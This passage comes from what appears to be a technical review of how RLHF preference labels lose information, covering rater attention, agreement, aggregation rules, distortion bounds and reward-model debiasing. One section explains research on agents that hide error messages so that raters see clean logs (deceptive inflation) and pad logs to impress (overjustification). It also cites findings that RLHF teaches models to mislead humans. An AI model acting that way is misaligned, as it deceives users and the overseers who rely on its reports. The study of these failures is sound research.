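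With a single fixed target, however, n labels with independent errors together carry up to nC bits, and the floor becomes 1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ M. It reaches zero at nine labels if each carries 1 bit, and at 57 if each carries 0.16 bits, the figure for two responses one point apart. A floor of zero means only that the theorem no longer rules out success. Error-free answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each about one binary digit of the target's number, would identify the target exactly. Xing (2026) proves a bound of this second kind in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. In that bound, the information from all labels about one fixed reward function adds up, even when each question depends on the earlier answers.

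Cao's claim therefore holds when each target gets one use of the channel. (*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) likewise states a floor for agents of unequal capacity as a rate per step.) This condition fits a person who has a particular wish on a particular occasion and gives the system a single reply. It fits a reward model less well, because a reward model pools tens of thousands of comparisons to learn one set of preferences.

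The floor can also remain when labels share their errors. If a rater misreads a response and then answers ten times from the same impression, the ten answers reveal H more precisely but can never contain more information about U than H does. The same limit applies to a thousand raters who share a misconception. How much a large dataset can recover therefore depends less on the number of labels than on whether raters make the same mistakes.

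Cao suggests that models trained past this point fit quirks of the feedback instead of what people want, and that this may explain why they flatter users. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but the paper has no experiment that could distinguish it from alternatives.

### Raters who choose how closely to look

One reason for shared errors is that some differences take more effort to see. Xing starts from rational inattention, an idea in economics that people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of finding out more. Suppose a rater maximises the expected payoff of the choice minus κ times the mutual information between the evidence and the choice. The log odds of choosing the first response (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) then equal a default tendency plus the payoff difference divided by κ. Xing uses a simpler model that this result motivates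 but does not strictly imply:

log odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ = d + a × [r(y₁) − r(y₂)].

The reward r is what the rater would assign after full consideration. The attention a, which Xing writes as β, is high when a difference is easy to check and close to zero when it is hard to check. The default d covers the influence of order, format and other eye-catching features. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where d is 0 and a is 1 for every pair.

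In this model, a near-even vote can come from a small gap or from low attention. A gap of 0.2 with attention 1 and a gap of 4 with attention 0.05 both lead 55% of raters to choose the better response, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.2 in both cases. The first pair might be two equally good poems, while the second might be a sound proof and a fluent one with a fatal error on its third page. Xing is concerned that the flaws that matter most for alignment are often like the error in that proof.

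When the gap between two responses is small, the information in a label is proportional to the square of the labeller's attention. By Xing's lower bound, a developer who wants to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 4 labels when attention times the gap is 1, and at least 325 when attention is a tenth as high and the gap is unchanged. If attention is zero, the developer can't reach that error rate with any number of labels.

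A statistician also cannot work out the attention from the choices, because the choices determine only the sum d + a × gap. If the defaults are free to vary, any set of rewards can fit any choice probabilities. Even with the defaults fixed at zero, any rewards that rank each pair's majority winner higher will fit, given the right attention for each pair. More comparisons of the same kind only help estimate the sum more precisely.

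This does little harm if attention is the same everywhere, since it only stretches or shrinks the scale of the rewards, but uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C again have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the difference between A and B is obvious (attention 2), while C's merits are hard to see (attention 0.4 against B and 0.2 against A). Raters prefer B to A 88% of the time, C to B 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Every majority is correct, yet a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison gives A a score of 0, C about 0.98 and B about 1.11. B scores higher than C because raters preferred B to A by a wide margin, while they preferred C to each of the others only narrowly. This is Xing's example with the letters rearranged.

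Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) would add up to zero apart from sampling noise. But 4.2% of the variation violated this rule, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone (p = 0.008). Uneven attention would produce such a result, but Xing points out that pooling voters with different tastes or prompts of different kinds would too. The excess was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

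A second dataset measures attention more directly, though in a much simpler task. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was nearer to a target angle, so the true gap was known. The slope relating choices to the gap, which corresponds to a, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 between participants. By the square rule, a label from the most sensitive person carries about 36 times as much information about a small gap as one from the least sensitive. Each additional second looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was nearer but only 0.0001 bits about how much nearer. Response times carried more information about the size of the gap. It is unknown whether people who judge essays vary as much, since eyesight also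 affects the slope in this task.

### How often raters agree

Agreement rates roughly indicate how noisy real labels are. If two raters are each right with probability q and err independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives each rater's implied accuracy, and the capacity formula for a yes-or-no channel converts that accuracy into bits.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates from earlier projects of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two members of the research team independently judged 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78.0%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.527. The table adds the InstructGPT figure.

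| What raters compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| Helpful and harmless answers | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Answers for InstructGPT | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Summaries of text | 73–77% | 84–87% | 0.36–0.44 |
| Answers, judged by two researchers | 78.0% | 87% | 0.45 |

The last two columns depend on the assumption that raters' errors are independent, and they are misleading when that assumption is false. For example, two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, but their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. People with different tastes may also disagree often, even when each reports their own preference faithfully. The columns are best read as measuring how much information a label gives about a shared ranking, if there is one.

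New raters may agree with an old dataset's labels even less often than would be expected from the dataset's own agreement figures. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 online participants pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their choices matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. If the old and new raters were equally reliable, that implies an accuracy of 67% and 0.09 bits per label.

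Wu's main experiment tested how well people know their own choices. After participants picked one of two responses, the next page sometimes presented the rejected one as their selection and asked for reasons. Participants failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. Wu infers that people construct their preferences partly while answering, rather than recalling stable ones. But the swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. It is stronger evidence against trusting the reasons that raters write afterwards.

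Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of them in HH-RLHF before training reward models. Reversing about 16% of labels at random halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly after 30% of labels were reversed at random, as expected, since random errors shrink a majority well before they overturn it. The damage depended heavily on which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Even a low overall error rate can therefore do serious damage if the errors are concentrated in the difficult pairs, as Xing's model predicts.

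### Order, length and the medium

Broukhim and colleagues tested whether people's preferences depend only on the words of a response or also on whether they read or hear it. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two responses, and made audio versions of the responses with a text-to-speech program. One group of online participants read the responses and another listened to them. Each person rated the responses to 20 prompts on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. After the team excluded people who failed an attention check, 94 participants remained, giving about nine ratings per response in each medium.

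Single ratings were unreliable. The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from raters' habits or chance. For one rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in speech, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging ratings increases reliability. If one rater has reliability ρ, the mean of k raters has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The mean of nine raters had a reliability of about 0.74 in text and 0.81 in speech. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 in text would take about 29 raters, whereas many preference datasets have a single label per pair. Cao's floor does not apply here because the raters judge the same fixed responses and much of their error is independent.

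Averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share. Both readers and listeners favored the response that came second, with a coefficient of 2.6 points on the 100-point scale (p = 0.012). Developers can cancel this effect on average by varying the order, but each label still contains it. The study always presented responses one after the other, so the result may not carry over to text shown side by side. Longer responses also earned higher ratings, with coefficients of 4.9 for readers and 3.5 for listeners, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.045). The effect may be smaller for listeners because they cannot skim or see at a glance which answer is longer.

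The response with the higher average rating was the same in both media for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Some of these disagreements must be noise, since two panels of readers would also disagree about close pairs, and agreement rose when the team counted only clear preferences. But noise does not explain all of them, because a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary between prompts. The standard deviation of that effect was about 13 points. The higher-rated response differed between media for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of self-contained prompts.

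There was no general shift towards one kind of response, so a developer could not fix the problem by adding a constant to the scores. Listeners also declared a winner at smaller differences in rating than readers did, with a median gap of 20 points in speech and 34 in text. More expressive voices partly closed this difference. The study used innocuous prompts, US participants and responses written to be read, and the size of the effect may differ for natural speech. Even so, developers who convert text datasets into speech and keep the old labels are training on preferences between written responses, which can differ from preferences between spoken ones.

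### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can be wrong when they can't see all the evidence. For example, a coding agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in this situation. In the paper's model, a rater sees an observation o of the full sequence of events s, forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and compares expected rewards under that belief. The standard RLHF algorithm treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything.

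Their example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them where nobody looks. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden message is worth −1, because the user will find out later and have less information about what went wrong. A rater who sees a clean log thinks success is 80% likely, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 95% of the time. A rater who could see everything that happened would prefer it 27% of the time.

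More comparisons make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer, because all raters see the same clean log. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater on average. In the example, a real success and a hidden failure both score 3, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to achieve the real success, which is harder.

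Lang and colleagues then show that when such a policy is worse than the true optimum, it must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its performance look better than it is, as with the hidden error. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail to reassure the user. The proof doesn't require the agent to intend anything. It also assumes the rater is otherwise close to ideal, with consistent beliefs and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad.

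The argument depends on what the rater believes. A rater who knew exactly how often this agent hides errors, and who reasoned perfectly, would discount a clean log by the right amount and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also consider developers who know the rater's beliefs and build them into the reward model. This improved performance in small proof-of-concept experiments, but some ambiguity may remain. In the example, the developer would learn only that 0.8 times the value of success plus 0.2 times the value of hidden failure equals 3. Values of 4 and −1 satisfy this, and so do 3 and 3, which would mean that the user doesn't care whether the installation worked.

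Lang and colleagues cite a study of language models by Wen and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whose title states its finding. The raters in that study worked under time limits and could have caught more errors with more time. Their situation therefore lies between the hidden log, which no effort would reveal, and Xing's evidence, which takes effort to examine and which a rater may decide to skip.

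## What is lost when judgements become one reward score

Even if raters see everything relevant, look carefully and record their verdicts correctly, the reward model still reduces their judgements to one number per response. That number can leave out information about what people want, such as who disagreed and how strongly. It can also reflect things unrelated to what they want, such as the length of an answer. These two faults need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

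### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so a constant can be added to all the scores for that prompt. If two answers to a tax question score 4 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt score 1 and 0, scores of 101 and 100 for the poems would fit the data just as well. The scores therefore don't show whether the better tax answer is better than the better poem, or whether either is any good. A developer who discards every response that scores below 2 is relying on constants that the reward model set without evidence from the comparisons.

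Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, within one prompt, the fitted rewards are unique apart from the constant if every response wins at least one comparison against every other.

Inconsistent choices between two responses can mean that an annotator sees little difference between them or isn't paying much attention. Consistent choices can likewise come from a strong preference, or from a weak one applied with few errors. Estimating how much people care from their choices therefore requires an assumption about the noise in those choices, usually that it is the same for everyone.

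### A majority that cares a little and a minority that cares a lot

Take two responses to one prompt. Seventy per cent of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while thirty per cent value A at 0 and B at 3. The average value is 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so a model that maximised average value would give B. With a noise scale of 1, a majority rater picks A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and a minority rater picks it with probability σ(−3) ≈ 0.047. A randomly chosen rater picks A with probability

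0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.526.

The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks A first, with a lead of log(0.526/0.474) ≈ 0.10. A weak penalty magnifies this lead, as it did the 51–49 split. With β = 0.02 and equal reference probabilities, the tuned policy produces A more than 99% of the time.

The minority loses because its members can't choose B more than 100% of the time, and they already choose it in 95% of comparisons. If B were worth 300 to them instead of 3, A's share of the pooled choices would fall only from 52.6% to 51.2%. With the original values, B has the higher average value once the minority exceeds 25% of raters, but it wins the pooled vote only once the minority reaches about 34%.

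*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives almost the same example and a general account of the bias. When the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, where a choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Raters with the firmest preferences therefore get the least weight. The weight is about 0.20 for someone who picks A 73% of the time and 0.05 for someone who picks B 95% of the time.

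One proposed remedy, the sign estimator, uses a loss that counts only how many comparisons the reward model orders correctly. It recovers the order of the average values if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people deviate from the average equally often and equally far in both directions. In a test on simulated personas that did not impose this symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. In the 70–30 example, disagreement is far from symmetric, and the estimator still ranks A first because A wins more votes.

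Suppose an engineer knows the population's make-up but not which of the two responses is A. A choice by a known member of the majority provides 0.16 bits of information about which response is A, and a choice by a known member of the minority provides 0.72 bits, for an average of 0.33 bits across the population. An anonymous choice provides 0.002 bits. Removing the raters' identities therefore loses more than 99% of the information, and by the data processing inequality, no later stage can recover it from those choices.

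Unlimited anonymous choices would show that raters choose A 52.6% of the time, but not whether the raters are divided. A population of identical people who all value A 0.10 above B would produce the same figure, and for them A really is the better response. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two populations. If the noise is independent each time, a rater's two answers match about 70% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the uniform one. A dataset that records who gave each answer preserves this evidence, but a standard reward model does not use it.

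### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include the rater's identity, the labelling instructions or a momentary lapse of reason. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but harms the students who depend on the grant.

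Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a term from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response wins against the others. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of each pair being compared, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response, subject to a penalty on large scores. No real dataset meets these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency of the standard fit.

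The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. Information about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because it divides users much more sharply than other content does. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, no deterministic method can recover even the order of the average values from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

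Average value is a debatable target, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Discounting strong preferences would then be a safeguard. The Borda count is also a voting rule with a known vulnerability to dishonest votes. A rater can help a favourite response by voting against its strongest rival even when the rival is good.

### How much average value can go missing

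Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. In the 70–30 example, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Their model has one prompt, a finite set of responses, values between 0 and 1, and unlimited comparisons. Raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, each with their own values but with a shared noise scale.

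Let g be the largest possible gap in value divided by the noise scale. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (g/2) × (1 + e^−g) / (1 − e^−g).

The bound D is 1.08 at g = 1, 1.66 at g = 3 and about 5 at g = 10. It gets worse as raters become more consistent, because the strength of a preference is inferred from the noise in their choices. A rater who wavers picks the preferred response more often when the gap between the two responses is larger, but if the rater never wavers, each choice shows only which response they like better.

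The proof constructs different populations of raters that produce indistinguishable comparisons. At g = 5, suppose that 20% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, a minority rater picks it 99% of the time and a majority rater picks it 38% of the time, for an average of 50%. The other responses also tie with one another. The special response has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but it can't be identified from the comparisons because every pair is tied.

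Standard RLHF's guarantee is weaker than the best possible one. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at most D², and for very consistent raters the worst case is at least about g, twice the best possible. With a limit on KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially with g. In the construction that proves this, almost every comparison involves a response that the reference model hardly ever gives. The fitted scores are accurate for those comparisons but misleading for the two responses the policy can choose between. Developers often compare responses from a model close to the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can go when the compared responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

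These ratios depend on where zero is set, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 10 to every value in the 70–30 example leaves all the choices unchanged but reduces the ratio from 1.29 to 1.02. The bounds are best used to rank methods under a common convention for zero, not to estimate how much worse off real users are.

### Majorities that no score can represent

A single reward score can also fail a developer who cares about majorities instead of averages. In the cycle described earlier, the three groups were equal and all three responses tied. If the groups are unequal, the reward model gives one response the highest score even though a majority prefers another.

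Suppose that 40% of raters rank response A over B over C, 40% rank C over A over B, and 20% rank B over C over A, and that all of them choose without error. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so no set of scores matches all three majorities. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A, C and B scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which predicts that 57% of raters will prefer A to C. A policy tuned hard to maximise these scores will give A, even though 60% of raters prefer C to A.

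Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the probability that a rater prefers one response to another instead of scores. It treats tuning as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when its response is preferred. The solution is a policy that no rival beats on average. In the example, this policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A rival that always gave A would tie with A, beat B 80% of the time and beat C 40% of the time, for an overall win rate of 50%.

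Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion never exceeds D, the lowest that any method can guarantee. The result holds with or without a limit on KL divergence and however the comparison pairs are sampled. But this guarantee concerns the worst case, and it does not recover the lost strength of preference. In the 70–30 example, without a KL limit, the policy that no other policy beats always gives A, the same mistake the Bradley–Terry fit makes.

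Giving up scores also has practical drawbacks. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. The solution can also require randomness, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and some people will get B, which 80% of raters think is worse than A.

### Scores with a spread

A less drastic change keeps the score and adds a measure of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution of values for each response. In one version the distribution is normal with mean m and variance v, and the model predicts that response a beats response b with probability

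Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(v_a + v_b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. A wide spread is supposed to reflect hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged one part of the data for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The reward models trained on the combined data were given no labels showing which standard applied to which pair. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe and one harmful response.

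| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with human helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% of values | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The spread improved safety only when the team used it to penalise disagreement, by scoring each response at the low end of its distribution. This lowers the score of an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The developer has to decide how cautious the scoring should be. In this test, cautious scoring left the categorical model's agreement on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%, two percentage points below that of the standard model trained on the same data. The jailbreak figures show which responses the reward models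 score higher, and a language model tuned with those reward models might behave differently.

The spread of a fitted distribution does not show whose values lie at which end. The impossibility result still applies, so the distribution's mean may not equal the population's average value.

### Serving different people differently

Keeping raters' judgements separate could achieve more than any way of merging them. In the 70–30 example, giving each group its favourite response would raise the average value to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, compared with 0.9 for the best single response, but the model would need information about who is asking.

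Variational preference learning tries to infer a user's preferences from their past comparisons. An encoder turns these comparisons into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the vector often ends up containing nothing about the user, which leaves an ordinary reward model with an unused input. In these cases, reversing every choice in a user's history did not change the encoder's output. They suggest this happens because noisy feedback makes the vector unreliable early in training, while the reward model can already fit the labels fairly well from the text of the prompt and response.

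To fix this, Kim and Kim pair each user with an invented opposite who made every choice the other way, and train the encoder to give the two users mirrored vectors. They tested the method on simulated users who each cared about one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness, with labels derived from GPT-4's ratings. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method predicted choices with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a standard reward model, 57.7% for a distributional one and 57.1% for the earlier personalised method. Training time hardly changed. The main drawback is that users must supply comparisons before the model can adapt to them, a burden that Kim and Kim acknowledge.

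*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that, with enough data, every group of users gets a distortion of at most D relative to the best single policy for that group. The method needs only one comparison per user, but the developer must define the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and in use. The groups may overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the KL limit permits, the distortion approaches 1. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The number of comparisons required grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

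### Filtering out what does not predict the label

A rater's choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit of information, but the answers can differ in length, tone, layout and thousands of other ways. A reward model can therefore reach a low loss by relying on any feature that happens to correlate with the raters' choices, and a policy tuned on its scores will then exaggerate that feature.

An information bottleneck makes the reward model pay for the information it keeps. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), insert an internal representation S between the responses X and the predicted label Y, and set the objective

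maximise I(S; Y) − λ I(X; S | Y).

The first term rewards information in S that helps predict the label. The second penalises information about the responses beyond what the label accounts for, with weight λ. Neither quantity can be computed directly for text, so training uses bounds on them. For each response, an encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution in every dimension of S. A small network then computes the score from a random draw from these distributions. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard normal.

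A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information about the response. Using a dimension to separate two kinds of response, with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 0.25, adds a penalty of about 2.3λ nats per response. Training keeps such a dimension only if it reduces the Bradley–Terry loss by more than this penalty.

This filter removes detail that doesn't help to predict labels, but a bias shared by the raters does help. If they tend to pick longer answers, length predicts the label and needs only one dimension, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it. A preference that divides raters may be more likely to be lost. In the 70–30 example, the difference between A and B provides only 0.002 bits of information about an anonymous label, so even a small penalty on retained information could lead the encoder to discard it. Compression that removes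 irrelevant detail from the scores can therefore also erase what remains of a minority's preferences.

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. They used its labels to train smaller reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used those to tune a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the standard reward model, the policy's score from the 7-billion-parameter model eventually fell as tuning continued (overoptimisation). With InfoRM it kept rising, even when the team reversed 25% of the labels. They then trained on real preference datasets and had GPT-4 judge the tuned models. On helpfulness prompts from Anthropic, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with a policy tuned using a standard reward model and lost 12.0%, with the rest tied. When the standard reward model was combined with a KL penalty, the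 InfoRM policy won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the same internal representation to monitor tuning. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the supervised model's responses in this space, while normal responses stayed close. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the centre and allows for correlations between dimensions. One tool reports the share of responses at distances that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should reach, and another lowers a response's reward as its distance increases. GPT-4 labelled which responses were exploitation and also compared the tuned models, so both the diagnosis and the reported improvement depend on an AI judge. An unusually good answer might also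 lie far from the supervised model's responses.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

A reward model can also go wrong by ignoring the question when it scores a response. If the preferred answer in most training pairs is the more polished one, the model can fit the labels by rewarding polish, and then give a high score to a polished answer that doesn't address the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the response. They derive the two parts from information theory without training additional models, and use the prompt-free values to prioritise comparisons in training. They report that this improves the reward model's performance on unfamiliar prompts and the alignment of the tuned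 model.

The part of a reward score that doesn't depend on the prompt isn't all error, since clear grammar is welcome in reply to almost any prompt. Separating this part from the rest shows where a score comes from, but deciding whether that source is legitimate is a separate judgement.

### Removing a bias by name

Developers who know which feature they distrust can target it directly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticise InfoRM for having no term for any particular bias. Their method, DIR, maximises the information that the predicted preference carries about the responses, minus λ times the information it carries about a named attribute, such as which response is longer. A second network predicts the attribute from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses.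 DIR trains the reward model to predict the preference labels while making the second network's predictions uninformative.

The length experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on about 80,000 comparisons. The preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), yet the standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate benchmark. DIR reduced this only to 0.47. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be better.

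Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B with PPO and compared average scores on nine benchmarks that have correct answers. The untuned model and the one tuned with InfoRM both scored 62.8, while the one tuned with DIR scored 66.2. Roughly three quarters of DIR's gain came from a single trivia benchmark, and its score on a reading test fell. InfoRM's lack of a gain doesn't contradict the earlier GPT-4 verdicts, because answers can become more appealing without becoming more accurate. However, these results came from a team with a competing method. In open-ended comparisons judged by a Qwen model, the model tuned with DIR beat the untuned model 54.3% of the time, with answers about 10% shorter.

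The results were much clearer for formatting. The team added misleading examples, about 2% of the training pairs, in which the preferred response differed from the other only in its use of bold type or lists. A standard reward model then favoured bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Formatting was easy to label and, in these examples, had no connection with quality. Length often accompanies thoroughness, so a larger λ removes more of the information about both.

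## How the arrangement of comparisons affects the reward model

Filters such as DIR change what the reward model learns from the training pairs. A developer can also choose which pairs to compare. Suppose raters make nine comparisons among ten responses. If they arrange the responses in a row and compare each with the next, estimating the reward difference between the first and last requires adding up all nine judgements. If they instead compare one response with each of the other nine, in a star, at most two judgements link any two responses. With a noise scale of 1, one numerical judgement of a reward difference has a variance of about 3.3, and the variances of independent judgements add up. The variance of the estimated difference, averaged over all pairs, is therefore about 12 for the row and 6 for the star, with nine labels in each case.

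Statisticians knew about this effect before anyone tuned a language model this way. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) relates the error of the estimated scores to the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records which items raters compared and how often. The paper also derives advice on which pairs to compare. It assumes that the comparisons connect all the items. A reward model also has to score responses that no rater saw, so Qiu and colleagues add a second kind of connection.

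### A network of six responses

An induced Bayesian network is a model whose nodes are all the possible responses to one prompt. Each comparison adds an edge between the two responses that the rater saw. Other edges, called inductive bias edges, join responses that are already related in the pretrained model. Two responses share an inductive bias edge if, across all the reward functions that fine-tuning the pretrained model could produce, the mutual information between their scores exceeds a set threshold.

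Given the score at one end of an edge, the score at the other end follows a logistic distribution. For a comparison edge, the distribution is centred where the two scores differ by the amount the rater reported. For an inductive bias edge, it is centred where the two scores are equal, and its width depends on the pair.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and take six possible answers:

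- P, "Eight minutes", and P′, "Boil it for eight minutes"
- Q, "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one", and Q′, "A soft yolk takes six minutes and a hard one ten"
- R, "Ask a cook", and R′, "A cook could tell you"

Inductive bias edges, each with a variance of 0.5, join P to P′, Q to Q′ and R to R′. Raters judged Q better than P′ by 2 points, P better than R by 3, and Q′ better than R′ by 6. They did not compare P with Q′.

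One path from P to Q′ goes through P′ and Q. Its steps add 0, 2 and 0 points, so Q′ should be about 2 points better than P. Their variances add up to 0.5 + 3.3 + 0.5 = 4.3, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 and a roughly 83% chance that Q′ is better.

The other path goes from P to R to R′ to Q′ and puts Q′ ahead by 3 points, with a variance of 7.1. Qiu and colleagues define the inference distance between two responses as the variance along the best path, so the distance here is 4.3 and the longer path doesn't count. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by precision, would put Q′ ahead by 2.4 points with a variance of 2.7. The theory therefore overstates the uncertainty of a reasoner who uses all the evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the weaker paths is an approximation.

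One argument for why a neural network would reason along paths of comparisons is that each comparison acts as a soft constraint, because a violated comparison keeps producing gradients. On this argument, a reward model that has finished training satisfies the constraints jointly, which is roughly equivalent to the best possible inference on the network of comparisons. The argument is an analogy and does not prove that any real reward model behaves this way.

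Path inference also depends on reward differences adding up. The egg example worked only because the raters' numbers shared a scale. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies weaker assumptions, including one under which the better item wins equally often however large the gap. P and Q′ would then beat R at the same rate, so those results wouldn't show which of the two is better. Under the weaker assumptions, the worst-case error stays above a constant for many common comparison graphs, even where a fit that assumes a Bradley–Terry-like formula would converge to the truth.

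### How spread out the responses are

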